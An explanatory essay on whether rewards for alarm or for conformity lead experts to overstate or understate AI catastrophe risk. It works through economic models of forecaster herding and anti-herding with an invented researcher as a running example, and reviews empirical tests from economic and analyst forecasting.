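# Do rewards for alarm make experts overstate the risk from AI?

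## What experts say about AI risk and what they believe

Journalists, legislators and pollsters regularly ask people who build or study artificial intelligence how likely it is to lead to catastrophe, and how soon. The answers vary enormously. Most of the audience cannot check the technical arguments, so they judge a claim partly by who makes it. Experts can gain or lose attention, money, jobs and the respect of colleagues by what they answer. Evidence about these motives bears mainly on whether experts say what they believe, rather than on whether their beliefs are true.

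Some critics say that experts inflate their warnings for gain. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls the most alarmed camp "fabulous at getting publicity" and at raising money (Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*), and others accuse the AI companies of using fear as marketing. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, makes the opposite complaint. He wrote that senior people tone down their private fears when they speak to the press (VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). Both complaints can be true of the field as a whole, since different people face different audiences, but not of the same statement by the same person.

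Before the current wave of warnings, Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that experts understate the danger, staying silent because alarm looks foolish. He drew on a 1968 experiment in which Latané and Darley let smoke seep into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned apathy. Yudkowsky thought the students feared embarrassment more than fire, and that a fire alarm works because it makes leaving the room socially safe. He argued that nothing will do the same for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks), because every sign of its approach will be open to dispute. He also described a conference panel whose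 eminent members agreed that such AI was far off. When he asked them to name the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not manage within two years, they fell silent, and then two of them offered tentative replies. He took their earlier assurance for "socially desirable verbal behavior". This anecdote is weaker evidence than the experiment, because panelists who go quiet over a hard question probably have no forecast ready, rather than a frightening one they are hiding.

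When Yudkowsky was writing, an expert who warned about AI got little in return except skepticism. By 2026, such a warning could bring a very large audience. According to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026), Coxon's resignation post drew more than 100 million views within days, while a nearly identical post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, drew 6.1 million. The reward is unreliable, since a similar warning from Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, reached only about a million. Still, an expert who wants people to listen has some reason to seek it.

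Economists had described this kind of pressure long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011) studied professional economic forecasters and noted that the public gives the most accurate one a disproportionate share of its attention. A forecaster who repeats what everyone else is saying therefore gains little even by being right, and does better to make a different forecast and hope it proves right. Levy writes in *Anti-herding and strategic consultation* that decision makers who care about their reputation also "excessively contradict public information", because disagreeing with the accepted view can make them look able. But Marinovic and colleagues also find that forecasters who want to seem well informed, and fear being conspicuously wrong, shade their forecasts toward the consensus. A listener can't tell from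 theory alone which pressure is stronger in a given expert.

### One headline, several explanations

An expert's *private estimate* is the probability or date the expert would give if nothing depended on the answer. The *public statement* is what the expert says to an audience under their own name. The *incentive distortion* is the part of the gap between the two that is caused by expected rewards or penalties.

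An expert's public and private estimates can also differ because of rounding, a careless paraphrase, or an estimate that was never firm. Estimates that aren't firm can shift considerably with how the question is asked. Yudkowsky cites a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers whose combined forecast gave even odds that machines would outdo people at every task within 44 years. Other respondents, randomly chosen, were asked about occupations instead of tasks, and their combined answer was 121 years. Yudkowsky attributed the difference to a social sense of what one ought to say. A reader of his essay suggested instead that the people asked about occupations, who had first given dates for a series of individual jobs, may have pushed their final answer later to stay consistent. On either explanation, a small difference between what someone says on stage and what they tell a friend is poor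 evidence that incentives caused it.

Now suppose a newspaper reports that Joan Pickering, an invented AI researcher, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 30%, while the usual figure among her colleagues is 10%. Ten per cent is plausible, since *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half gave at least that chance to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The colleagues' figure represents the *common prior*, the view everyone shares before any expert adds private information, which in practice is the consensus. Pickering's *private signal* is whatever she knows or judges that the others do not. If she is honest, she weighs the two together, arrives at 30% and says 30%, so the newspaper's figure is what she believes.

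A researcher who tells a newspaper that the risk from AI is 30% may privately believe a different number. She might believe 15% but say 30% because too many researchers say 15% for her to stand out. This is called *anti-herding*, or exaggeration, which means reporting a view further from the consensus than one's private estimate. Or she might believe 50% but say 30% because her colleagues would think a researcher who said 50% was a crank. This is called *herding*, which means reporting a view closer to the consensus than one's private estimate. The newspaper's readers see 30% either way, but they should adjust it down in the first case and up in the second.

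Anti-herding can also lower an estimate. A sceptic who privately believes the risk is 5% but announces 0.1% is exaggerating just as Pickering was. So a reward for standing out does not by itself make public estimates of risk too high. In the basic model of Marinovic and colleagues, upward and downward exaggerations cancel out on average. A consistent bias requires a reward for one particular answer, as when a stock analyst's cheerful forecasts attract investment-banking business. Anyone who argues that incentives make experts overstate AI risk has to show that experts are rewarded for alarm in particular, or that those who stand out mostly do so by being more alarmed.

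A *selection effect* is a distortion in what the public hears caused by who speaks or is quoted, even if each speaker is sincere. Pickering believes the risk is 30% and says so, but the reporter called twenty researchers, heard about 10% from nineteen of them, and based the headline on Pickering's figure. Pickering has misled nobody, but readers still get a wrong idea of the field. The choice of quotation matters even for a single speaker. Lichtenberg reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about risk, puts the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20%, while Alexander quotes him at 10% to 50%.

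The hardest case to detect is *sincere bias*, in which rewards or the people around them have shifted what speakers believe, so they are honest but still biased. Pickering believes the risk is 30%. If she had spent the past ten years with other friends and other funders, the same evidence would have led her to 12%. An anonymous survey would not catch this, because she would give the same answer. A bet might catch some of it. Yudkowsky compares people who misread their own beliefs to a fan who loudly predicts a win for the home team but backs down when someone proposes a bet.

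An expert who honestly defers to colleagues looks, from outside, exactly like one who is herding. An *independent impression* is an expert's own estimate before adjusting for what other experts think. Suppose Pickering's is 50%. She notices that able colleagues say 10%, concludes that she has probably missed something, and lowers her estimate to 30%. That is now her private estimate, so she is not distorting anything when she states it. When an expert admits to being "personally" more worried than their official number, the listener needs to know whether the expert lowered that number out of modesty or fear.

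### Measuring the gap in log odds

Percentage points are a poor ruler for comparing these distortions, because a step of five points means little near 50% and a great deal near zero. A better ruler starts from the odds, p/(1−p), where p is the probability, and takes their natural logarithm:

log odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19 and log odds of −2.94. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9 and log odds of −2.20, and 50% means even odds and log odds of zero. Doubling the odds adds 0.69 to the log odds, whatever the expert's starting estimate. It raises a 5% estimate to about 9.5% and a 50% estimate to about 67%, and no increase in the odds can raise an estimate above 100%.

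| How Pickering's headline came about | Private estimate | Public statement | Incentive distortion, in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Anti-herding | 15% | 30% | +0.89 |
| Herding | 50% | 30% | −0.85 |
| Selection effect | 30% | 30% | 0 (the skew lies in who gets quoted) |
| Sincere bias | 30% | 30% | 0 (the skew lies in the belief) |

On the log-odds scale, upward and downward pressures can be added. The anti-herding Pickering moved 15 points and the herding one 20, but on this scale the two shifts are nearly equal and opposite. An expert who felt both pressures at once would say almost exactly what she believed, though only by coincidence. Marinovic and colleagues find the same possibility in their model, where the rewards for standing out and for fitting in offset each other only at one precise balance. Adding the pressures assumes, for simplicity, that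 they act independently, but an expert's fear of ridicule may well shrink once she has an admiring audience.

Log odds also reveal exaggeration at low probabilities. The sceptic who went from 5% to 0.1% moved by less than five percentage points, but his log odds fell by almost 4, more than four times as much as Pickering's rose. For a government deciding how much to spend on prevention, though, the difference in percentage points often matters more, and by that measure Pickering's 15-point shift is the larger one. Exaggeration of a forecast date can be measured in years.

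### What a motive does and does not show

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a Goldman Sachs conference in September 2026 that there was so much talk of AI and cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products. "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Two months earlier he had called the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense". But Huang has a stake too, because he can sell more chips if AI grows and governments restrict it less. A motive can't be enough to refute a claim, since people on both sides have motives, and the claim that AI could end humanity and its denial can't both be false. Erik Gordon, a business professor whom Axios interviewed, thought that Huang was "talking his own book" and was also a genuine optimist. If so, Huang may be sincerely biased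 toward reassurance.

A distorted statement can still be true. If Pickering believes 15% but says 30%, and the evidence best supports 30%, she has misreported her belief but given the public the better number. She may also sincerely report 30% on the basis of a bad argument. Marcus grants that people at some of the companies really do hold these fears, but argues at length that the fears are mistaken. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, reaches a compatible view from media studies, that a warning can both describe a real risk and help sell a product. Lichtenberg applies to Coxon's post the idea of an availability cascade, from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep repeating it. This can happen with true claims as easily as with false ones, so a warning's popularity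 doesn't establish whether it is true.

An expert's motives still affect how much weight her testimony deserves. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is serious, and an expert with nothing at stake would warn 80% of the time if it were serious and 10% of the time if it were not. Her warning is eight times as likely if the danger is serious, so it multiplies the listener's odds by eight and raises the listener's estimate to 47%. Now suppose a reward for alarm leads her to warn in half the cases where she would otherwise have stayed silent. She would then warn 90% of the time if the danger were serious and 55% of the time if it were not. The ratio falls to about 1.6, so the same warning raises the estimate only to 15%. If she would warn regardless of the facts, the estimate stays at 10%.

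The warning doesn't lower the listener's estimate below 10% in any of these cases. Learning that an expert has a motive to warn is a reason to give her warning less weight, or none, but it isn't evidence of safety. If she doesn't warn despite the reward for alarm, her silence carries exactly as much weight as it would have without the reward, enough in this example to lower the listener's estimate to about 2%. Similarly, a reward for calm weakens people's reassurances but not their warnings.

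There are two more reasons not to discount experts' estimates automatically. The people with the most at stake often have the best private information, and VandeHei and Allen think it reckless to dismiss company insiders, who have seen models that the public has not. A bias also does little harm if readers know its size. In the model of Marinovic and colleagues, an observer who fully understands a forecaster's incentives can work out the honest forecast from the distorted one. If readers knew that Pickering always added 0.89 to her log odds, they could subtract it and recover her 15%. With real experts, however, nobody knows the size of the bias, and its direction is often uncertain too.

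Anyone who wants to correct an expert's estimate of AI risk for incentives should first work out whether the people who employ, fund and applaud that expert reward higher or lower estimates. They should then compare the size of those rewards with the penalties for saying the same thing. The next step is to look for measured gaps between what experts say under their own names and what they say in anonymous surveys or to colleagues, because an incentive that looks strong on paper may have very little effect on what experts say. It is worth combining the incentives and adjusting the estimate only after these steps.

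## When reputation rewards exaggeration and when it rewards caution

Before they helped model the pull between fitting in and standing out, Ottaviani and Sørensen studied each pressure separately in *The strategy of professional forecasting* (2006). They asked what economic forecasters would report if they cared about how their forecasts made them look, and derived formulas for how far those reports would depart from an honest forecast. We can apply the formulas to a forecast date for an AI milestone to estimate roughly how large the distortions could be and what makes them grow or shrink.

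### One signal, three forecasts

The forecasters in the model predict a quantity x, such as the number of years until AI reaches a certain milestone. Public information gives them all the same prior for x, a bell curve with mean m and precision ν. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a high ν means that public information narrows x down a lot. Each forecaster also has a private signal s, which equals x plus a random error with precision τ. They all report at the same time. Later everyone learns x, and the audience judges the forecasters.

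The most accurate forecast is a weighted average of the signal and the prior mean:

honest forecast = m + w × (s − m), where w = τ/(τ+ν)

Suppose the consensus puts the milestone 20 years away, while Joan Pickering's own research points to 4 years, which is her independent impression. Public information is three times as precise as her research (ν = 3, τ = 1), so her research gets a weight of 0.25. She moves a quarter of the way from 20 toward 4 and forecasts 16 years, which is her private estimate.

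Now suppose that Pickering wants above all to look well informed. Her audience can't see her signal, but if they assume she is honest, they can work it out from her forecast. If she says 16, four years below the consensus of 20, they infer that her signal was sixteen years below it, at 4. When the milestone arrives, they will compare that signal with the truth. Pickering expects the truth to be around 16, so she expects a signal of 4 to look inaccurate. She would rather they thought her signal was 16. An honest forecaster with that signal would go a quarter of the way from 20 to 16 and say 19, so Pickering says 19.

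The weight on Pickering's signal has fallen to (τ/(τ+ν))², or 0.0625. She discounts the signal once because it is noisy, which is honest, and again to hide how noisy it was. Ottaviani and Sørensen explain in a companion paper, *Reputational cheap talk* (2006), that experts fear listeners will attribute an extreme prediction to bad information. Scharfstein and Stein had argued in 1990 that managers copy one another because an error does less harm to a reputation when others make it too. Pickering, however, would have a reason to move her forecast toward 20 even if she were the only forecaster.

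Her trick works only on listeners who infer her signal and also take her at her word. Listeners who simply measured the distance between her forecast and the outcome would give her every reason to say 16. And if they knew that she shades, they would correct for it, and she would have to shade further to fool them. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that this can't settle down, in equilibrium, into any pattern that lets listeners recover her exact signal. (In an equilibrium, each side is responding as well as it can to the other.) Forecasts become vague instead of shaded. In the simplest informative case, the forecaster says only whether her signal is below or above the consensus, and the best estimates a listener can draw from the two messages are

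m − √(2τ/(πν(ν+τ))) and m + √(2τ/(πν(ν+τ)))

Suppose Pickering's signal is typically off by 12 years (its standard deviation), which makes the consensus typically off by about 7. Listeners then take "sooner than most people think" to mean about 17 years and "later than most people think" to mean about 23. She says "sooner" whether her research pointed to 4 years or to 19. Her listeners are right on average, but most of what she knew is lost, and no correction can recover it. In another equilibrium, forecasters say nothing informative. So an expert who won't go beyond "it could come sooner than we expect" may be protecting a reputation without leaning toward alarm or calm.

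A contest changes the incentive completely. Here the forecaster closest to the truth takes the prize, as when a newspaper profiles the winner of its annual survey. With very many forecasters, Pickering's expected prize is the chance that the truth lands on her forecast, divided by the number of rivals who would be right along with her. At 16 she is at the top of her own bell curve, where the chance of being right hardly changes if she moves a little. But her rivals are gathered around 20, so every step away from 20 leaves her with fewer people to share with. She therefore goes past 16. The weight on the signal in equilibrium is

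C = (√(τ²+4ντ) − τ) / (2ν)

With τ = 1 and ν = 3 that is 0.434, and she forecasts about 13 years. If her rivals are all doing the same, moving from 16 years to 13 lowers her chance of being right by about 11%, but the number of rivals who would share the prize falls by about 17%, so her expected prize rises by about 7%.

How much Pickering exaggerates depends on how much her rivals do. If they were all honest, their forecasts would bunch so tightly around 20 that she would want to be as extreme as possible. She has this unlimited incentive whenever the public information is more than about 1.6 times as precise as the signals. When everybody exaggerates, the rivals' forecasts are more spread out, so she gains less by moving away from them. At a weight of 0.434, nobody gains by exaggerating more or less.

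The same incentives would affect Pickering if she were a sceptic. If her signal were 36 years instead of 4, her honest forecast would be 24 years. She would lower it to 21 for the sake of her reputation, or raise it to about 27 to win a contest. In the contest, a sceptic exaggerates by the same three years as an alarmist, but in the other direction.

| | Weight on signal | Forecast if signal is 4 years | Forecast if signal is 36 years | Typical error of one forecast | Average of very many forecasts if the truth is 8 years |
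|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.25 | 16 | 24 | 6.0 years | 17.0 |
| Shaded toward the consensus | 0.0625 | 19 | 21 | 6.5 years | 19.3 |
| Contest | 0.434 | about 13 | about 27 | 6.5 years | 14.8 |

### Worse forecasts, better average

The last two columns of the table seem to conflict. Each contest forecast is less accurate than an honest one, yet the average of many contest forecasts is closer to the truth. Marinovic and colleagues give a formula that explains both. If a forecaster puts weight α on the signal, the variance of the forecast's error is

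(1−α)²/ν + α²/τ

The first term comes from relying on a consensus that may be wrong, and the second from noise in the forecaster's own signal. The honest weight minimizes their sum, so any other weight makes an individual forecast less accurate. But when many forecasters have independent noise, averaging their forecasts removes the second term, and the average misses the truth by a fraction 1−α of the consensus's error. That fraction is 75% for honest forecasters, about 57% for contestants, and about 94% for forecasters who shade toward the consensus.

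The average of honest forecasts does badly because every forecaster has already included the public information, so the average gives it too much weight. This kind of exaggeration therefore helps a reporter who can interview a hundred experts, but not a reader who has only one to go on.

This advantage depends on experts making different mistakes. AI researchers read many of the same papers and watch the same systems improve, so part of the error in their signals is probably shared. Averaging can't remove shared error. With the weights in the table, the contest average loses its advantage once shared error accounts for more than about 64% of the variance of the signals' errors.

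A reader who knew which pressure a forecaster was under could undo the distortion and do better than average. Contest forecasts lie too far from the consensus, and multiplying the distance by 0.58 (0.25 divided by 0.434) restores the honest forecast. Shaded forecasts lie too close, and the distance has to be multiplied by 4. Suppose the consensus is 20 years and a newspaper prints Pickering's forecast as 19. If she was honest, her private estimate is 19. If she was competing for a prize, it is about 19.4, and if she was protecting her reputation, it is 16. A reader who takes the 19 at face value is off by about 0.4 years if she was exaggerating, but by 3 years if she was shading.

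Real experts usually face some of both pressures. Marinovic and colleagues write θ for the strength of the reputational motive relative to the contest motive, and find that the weight on the signal becomes

α(θ) = ( √( τ(4ν+τ) − 8θν²/(τ+ν) ) − τ ) / (2ν)

In Pickering's case, α is 0.434 when θ is zero and falls to 0.25, the honest value, when θ is 0.375. It reaches zero when θ is about 0.67, and above that vague forecasts replace precise ones. In this mixed version, forecasters still shade their forecasts even when the audience understands the shading perfectly.

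The amount of exaggeration also depends on how precise the consensus is. If it is a third as precise as Pickering's signal, the honest weight is 0.75 and the contest weight is 0.79, so with a signal of 4 she would exaggerate by less than a year. If it is a hundred times as precise, the honest weight is about 0.01 and the contest weight is almost 0.10. Experts who know hardly anything beyond what is public have the most to gain, proportionally, from pretending to know more. A wide spread of expert forecasts is therefore weak evidence that any of them has special knowledge.

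The formulas so far are for dates and other quantities, but competition seems to affect probabilities in a similar way. According to a summary by the investment-research firm CXO Advisory, Lichtendahl and Winkler showed in 2007 that forecasters who want to beat one another state more extreme probabilities, as if they were overconfident. If "extreme" means close to 0% or 100%, this counts against the idea that competition inflates estimates of catastrophe. A researcher who privately puts the risk at 10% would do better in such a contest by announcing 3% than 30%.

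### When being right alone is worth more

Even without a contest for a fixed prize, experts can gain from standing out if employers or audiences prefer someone with no equal. In the model in *Herding and anti-herding* (Effinger and Polborn, 2001), two experts speak in turn, and an expert is most valuable as the only smart one. If being the only smart one is valuable enough, the second expert always contradicts the first, whatever the second privately thinks. Otherwise the second may herd.

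A simplified calculation shows roughly how much is "enough". Suppose the second expert thinks there is a 70% chance that the first is right, and that an expert who turns out to be wrong gets nothing. Agreeing gives a 70% chance of a shared success, and disagreeing gives a 30% chance of a solitary one. Disagreeing is the better choice if a solitary success is worth more than 2.33 times a shared one. That could well be true for someone who lives on books and speaking fees, but it probably isn't for a salaried researcher in a large team.

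Rivalry alone does not produce this result. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen show that experts who care about their standing relative to others behave just as they would if they cared only about their own, provided that their errors are independent and their payoff is an ordinary expected value. Under those conditions, the audience learns nothing from Pickering's forecast about how good her rivals are, so she can't lower their standing by changing it. This no longer holds if experts share sources of error or if the top-ranked expert gets the whole reward. Both conditions seem likely in AI, where experts draw on common evidence and a few well-known ones get most of the invitations.

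Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias In Macroeconomic Forecasts*, consider forecasters who have no private information at all. They agree completely about the probability of each outcome. Their employers pay them partly for accuracy and partly for publicity, which goes to whoever turns out to be right and which they must share if several are. If n(x) is the number who forecast an outcome at distance x from the mean, and f(x) is the probability they all assign to it, then in equilibrium

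n(x) = P f(x) / (k + r x²)

where P is the value of the publicity, r is the importance of accuracy relative to publicity, and k takes whatever value makes the numbers add up to the whole profession. When employers care only about accuracy, everyone forecasts the mean. When they care only about publicity, r is zero and the forecasts spread out in exact proportion to the probabilities. If a hundred experts all think there is a 10% chance that the milestone will arrive within five years, ten of them will predict that it will. Each of the ten thinks the prediction will probably fail, and a newspaper reader would see a profession divided between optimists and pessimists when there is no disagreement in it.

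Laster and colleagues also show that the forecasters whose pay depends most on publicity take the positions furthest from the mean, on both sides, while those whose employers use the forecasts for planning stay near the middle. The average remains unbiased as long as the probabilities are symmetric, because a crowd on one side makes the other side more attractive. They add that the business press praises the best forecaster and has little reason to name the worst, so a bold forecast that fails does little harm to a forecaster's reputation. Something similar probably happens with AI, since a failed prediction of imminent upheaval seldom makes news.

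The decision makers in Levy's model contradict the accepted view to look capable, even though they are not competing for a prize. Some even refuse free advice. Advisers who care only about a good outcome expect the decision maker to overreact against the accepted view, so they slant their recommendations to compensate. An earlier version of the work, *Strategic Consultation in the Presence of Career Concerns* (2000), stresses that this behavior does not require competition for wages or a future job. An AI researcher with a secure post and no book to sell can therefore still have a motive to dissent.

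### Experts who know how good they are

When Pickering shaded her forecast to 19, she knew no more than her audience about how good her research was. In 1994 Trueman analysed the case where forecasters do know how good their research is, and the pressure can then reverse. Better experts have more precise signals and rightly give them more weight, so their honest forecasts typically lie further from the consensus. With the figures used above, Pickering's honest forecasts would typically differ from the consensus by about 3.5 years, and those of an expert with three times her precision by about 4.9. An audience that knows this will take distance from the consensus as a sign of ability, so Pickering can look like the better expert by moving her forecast further from the consensus than her evidence justifies.

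Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that this temptation exists when the audience expects honest forecasts from experts of unknown quality. Marinovic and colleagues add that its strength depends on how precise the public information behind the consensus is. Forecasters exaggerate to show their ability when that information is precise. When the outcome is very uncertain, everybody's forecasts are scattered anyway, so a bold forecast is little evidence of ability and forecasters are cautious. There is no precise public information about when or whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so on this account experts have more reason to be cautious than to exaggerate.

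Theorists disagree about whether reputation makes people bolder or more cautious over a career. In *Herding over the career* (1999), Avery and Chevalier find that managers with no private knowledge of their own ability follow others, while those with enough of it deliberately go against them. People learn how good they are by working, so managers should grow bolder with experience. Prendergast and Stole had predicted the opposite in 1996, in a model where a manager makes repeated decisions about the same unchanging question. Newcomers overreact to what they learn in order to seem perceptive, and later they become reluctant to change course because doing so would be an admission that they had been wrong. AI risk resembles this model in one way, since researchers often spend decades on the same question in public, and someone known for twenty years as a pessimist or a sceptic would have to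 admit a mistake to change sides.

Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2025) offer a reason why a strong reputation might make experts cautious. In their model, an expert chooses between recommending a risky action and a safe one, and recommends the risky action only when their private signal is strong enough. If a failure reveals at least as much about a highly regarded expert's ability as a success does, concern for reputation makes that expert more conservative. In AI, which recommendation is risky may depend on the expert's position. An academic who tells a newspaper that the technology may kill everyone risks their reputation by giving the warning. A safety adviser whom a company asks whether to release a new system risks theirs by saying yes, so a warning is the safe choice. The same concern for reputation could therefore keep the academic silent and make the adviser overcautious.

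### How well this fits a catastrophe

Ottaviani and Sørensen have a separate result for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a catastrophe will happen. Suppose people think that experts like Pickering get such questions right 70% of the time, and that she knows no more about her own ability than they do. She can honestly report what her research suggests only if the consensus probability lies between 30% and 70%. If the consensus puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and her research points to danger, her estimate rises to about 21%. She still expects no catastrophe, so "no" is the answer most likely to make her look good. She would also say "no" if her research had been reassuring, so listeners learn nothing from her answer. Concern for reputation therefore suppresses warnings about unlikely disasters in particular, even when each expert has useful evidence.

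Pickering's choice is different if she knows that she is good. Suppose able experts are right 80% of the time and the rest 60%, and each knows which kind they are. In the most informative equilibrium, able experts whose evidence points to danger always warn, even though they think the chance of catastrophe is only about 31%. Less able experts with such evidence sometimes warn. Experts whose evidence is reassuring never warn. A listener should therefore treat "it will happen" as real evidence of danger, but not take it literally. An expert who can state a percentage isn't limited to warning or keeping quiet, though headlines often reduce the percentage to a yes or a no.

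Most of the results so far about reputation and contests assume that someone eventually checks the forecasts. Ottaviani and Sørensen restrict their basic model to outcomes that people can later observe and that the forecasts can't affect. A forecast of when AI will gain a specific capability can meet the first condition, which is why the milestone made a suitable example. A probability of catastrophe within a century can't be checked during the expert's career. Even the eventual outcome wouldn't show which probability was right, because a century without a catastrophe is compatible with both 10% and 40%.

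How experts behave when nobody can check their claims depends on details that are hard to observe. Marinovic and colleagues point out that if the outcome never became known, forecasters who care only about reputation and don't know their own ability would repeat the consensus, because any departure could only reveal noise. In Prendergast and Stole's model, the audience never sees the outcome either, but the managers know how good their information is, and they exaggerate. *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage* (Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez, 2025) models two experts, one with a better reputation than the other, whose audience learns the truth only some of the time. When that is not very likely, the expert with the better reputation may contradict both her rival and her own evidence. She has little to gain from being proved right, and the disagreement keeps the audience from discovering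 that the rival is good. The paper mentions climate change and Brexit as debates where this could happen, because it is hard to know what would have followed from a different choice. The result requires an expert who compares herself with others and knows that her information is imperfect. A famous researcher who contradicts a less famous one about AI risk may be doing this, or may just disagree.

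A further difficulty is that nobody could be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction. In the model of Laster and colleagues, the number of people who predict an outcome depends on the publicity they would enjoy if it came true, so forecasters who cared only about eventual vindication would never predict extinction. Someone who says that AI won't kill everyone by 2030 can claim a success in 2030, while someone who says that it will can be proved wrong but can never benefit from being right. Taken literally, the model implies that a contest for accuracy rewards reassurance. The asymmetry is weaker for smaller disasters and for forecasts of capabilities, where an expert who correctly predicted what AI systems would be able to do gains credibility when talking about what they might do next.

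If experts are rewarded for alarm about extinction, the reward has to come when they give the warning. Coxon's resignation post reached an enormous audience within days, long before anyone could check the fear behind it. Unlike the prize in a contest, this kind of reward doesn't depend on being right and can favor one particular answer. Marinovic and colleagues include such a case, in which the audience rewards forecasts that lean one way. Forecasters then shift their forecasts in that direction by an amount that doesn't depend on their signal. The shift is larger for forecasters with better information and smaller where public information is precise. Averaging the forecasts of a hundred experts with the same reward for alarm would leave the bias as large as it is in each forecast.

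The second condition, that forecasts can't affect the outcome, fails as well. If Pickering warns of a disaster and governments prevent it, she will appear to have been wrong. An expert who foresees this has a reason to keep quiet. But she may also want governments to act, and could overstate the danger to persuade them, even if doing so didn't help her career. Ottaviani and Sørensen leave such motives out to isolate the effects of reputation.

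In these models, experts also differ only because they have seen different evidence. But AI experts often agree about what current systems can do and disagree about the future because they started from different assumptions about intelligence or how institutions behave. Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge that such differences would make honest forecasters look like exaggerators. Someone who starts from 10% may see an estimate of 90% as a bid for attention, even if it is an honest conclusion from premises that few people accept.

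A reward for standing out can also reverse the direction of exaggeration when the consensus moves. Suppose Pickering's research consistently points to a milestone 12 years away. When the consensus is 20 years, her honest forecast is 18, but in a contest she says 16.5, which sounds alarmed. If the consensus then drops to 6 years, her honest forecast becomes 7.5, but in a contest she says 8.6, which sounds complacent. With the same evidence and motive, she has gone from exaggerating how soon the milestone will come to exaggerating how late it will come.

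This has probably happened to some extent in AI. The eminent panelists whom Yudkowsky described in 2017 agreed that human-level AI was far off, so a researcher who wanted to seem original could say that it was near. By 2026, warnings of extinction were reaching tens of millions of people, and an expert could stand out by calling the warnings nonsense. The consensus also differs between audiences. If a researcher puts the risk at 30%, a wish to stand out would push her estimate up among colleagues who say 10% and down among friends who say 60%. A listener therefore has to find out what a speaker's audience believed at the time before discounting her statement as contrarian.

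## How forecasters behaved in fields where outcomes are known

Theory doesn't settle whether experts who care about their standing mostly exaggerate or mostly herd. Economists have studied this using forecasts of growth, company profits and exchange rates, because many experts in those fields make numerical forecasts and the outcomes are usually known within a year or two. Economists can't observe a forecaster's private estimate in these fields either, but exaggeration and herding produce different patterns of error, so they can use a large collection of forecasts to tell which is present.

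### Detecting exaggeration from errors

Suppose again that the consensus puts a milestone 20 years away. When Joan Pickering's research points to 4 years, the milestone arrives after 16 years on average, so her honest forecast is 16. If she says 13 to win a contest, she is three years too low on average. When her research points to 36 years, the average outcome is 24, and her contest forecast of 27 is three years too high. Her contest forecasts are therefore positively correlated with their errors (forecast minus outcome). If she instead shades toward the consensus and says 19 and 21, the correlation is negative. Honest forecasts have no correlation with their errors, because if Pickering could tell from her own forecast which way it was likely to miss, she would already have changed it.

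Forecasts of economic growth vary less from year to year than growth itself does, as honest forecasts must, because they leave out whatever the forecaster couldn't foresee. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that the popular press often misreads the resulting errors as herd behavior. Agreement among forecasters is also little evidence of herding, because people with weak private information will honestly stay close to what everyone knows.

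Marinovic and colleagues applied the error test to 1,318 forecasts of US growth that *Business Week* published between 1972 and 2004. The correlation between forecast and error was 0.41. They estimated that forecasters gave their private information a weight of 0.27, while honest forecasters would have given it 0.13, so the typical forecast was about twice as far from the consensus as an honest one would have been. The effect of concern for reputation was too small to distinguish from zero.

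All those forecasts concern only 33 years, and everyone who forecast the same year met the same surprises, so the sample is effectively smaller than it looks. The error test also can't separate an incentive distortion from sincere bias, because a forecaster who honestly believed her research was about two and a half times as precise as it was would put the same excessive weight on it. Marinovic and colleagues accept that overconfidence, or differing starting assumptions, could explain part of the result.

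### The overshooting test

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, designed a test that copes better with shared surprises. For each forecast, they noted whether it was above or below the consensus when the analyst issued it, and whether it later turned out too high or too low. An honest best estimate should be too high about half the time and too low about half the time, wherever the consensus was. An analyst who exaggerates will overshoot the outcome more often in the direction in which she left the consensus. The test statistic is the average of two shares:

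S = ½ × (share of above-consensus forecasts that were too high + share of below-consensus forecasts that were too low)

Honest forecasts give an S of 0.5, exaggeration gives a higher S, and herding gives a lower one. The figures below are invented, and each case has 100 profit forecasts above the consensus and 100 below it.

| Case | Above consensus and too high | Below consensus and too low | S |
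|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Honest, in a bad year for profits | 70 | 30 | 0.50 |
| Exaggerated | 60 | 60 | 0.60 |
| Exaggerated, in a bad year for profits | 78 | 40 | 0.59 |
| Herding | 40 | 40 | 0.40 |

When profits are unexpectedly low across the board in a given year, more forecasts turn out too high, both above and below the consensus. This raises the first share and lowers the second, so their average hardly changes. Optimism common to all the analysts cancels out in the same way.

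Bernhardt and colleagues applied the test to quarterly profit forecasts by American analysts from 1989 to 2001, covering 4,456 firms. They found that analysts exaggerate, overshooting the consensus in the direction of their private information. Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues (2008), in *Do German security analysts herd?*, repeated the test on 77,279 annual forecasts for German companies from 1994 to 2005. Of the forecasts above the consensus, 61.7% were too high, and of those below it, 54.9% were too low, which average to an S of 0.583. Honest analysts would have scored 0.5, so this does not mean that 58% of the forecasts were exaggerated. S was above 0.5 in all twelve years and came closest to it in 1998, when 83% of all forecasts were too high. Large shared surprises pull S toward 0.5, so the test is more likely to miss exaggeration than to show it where there is none.

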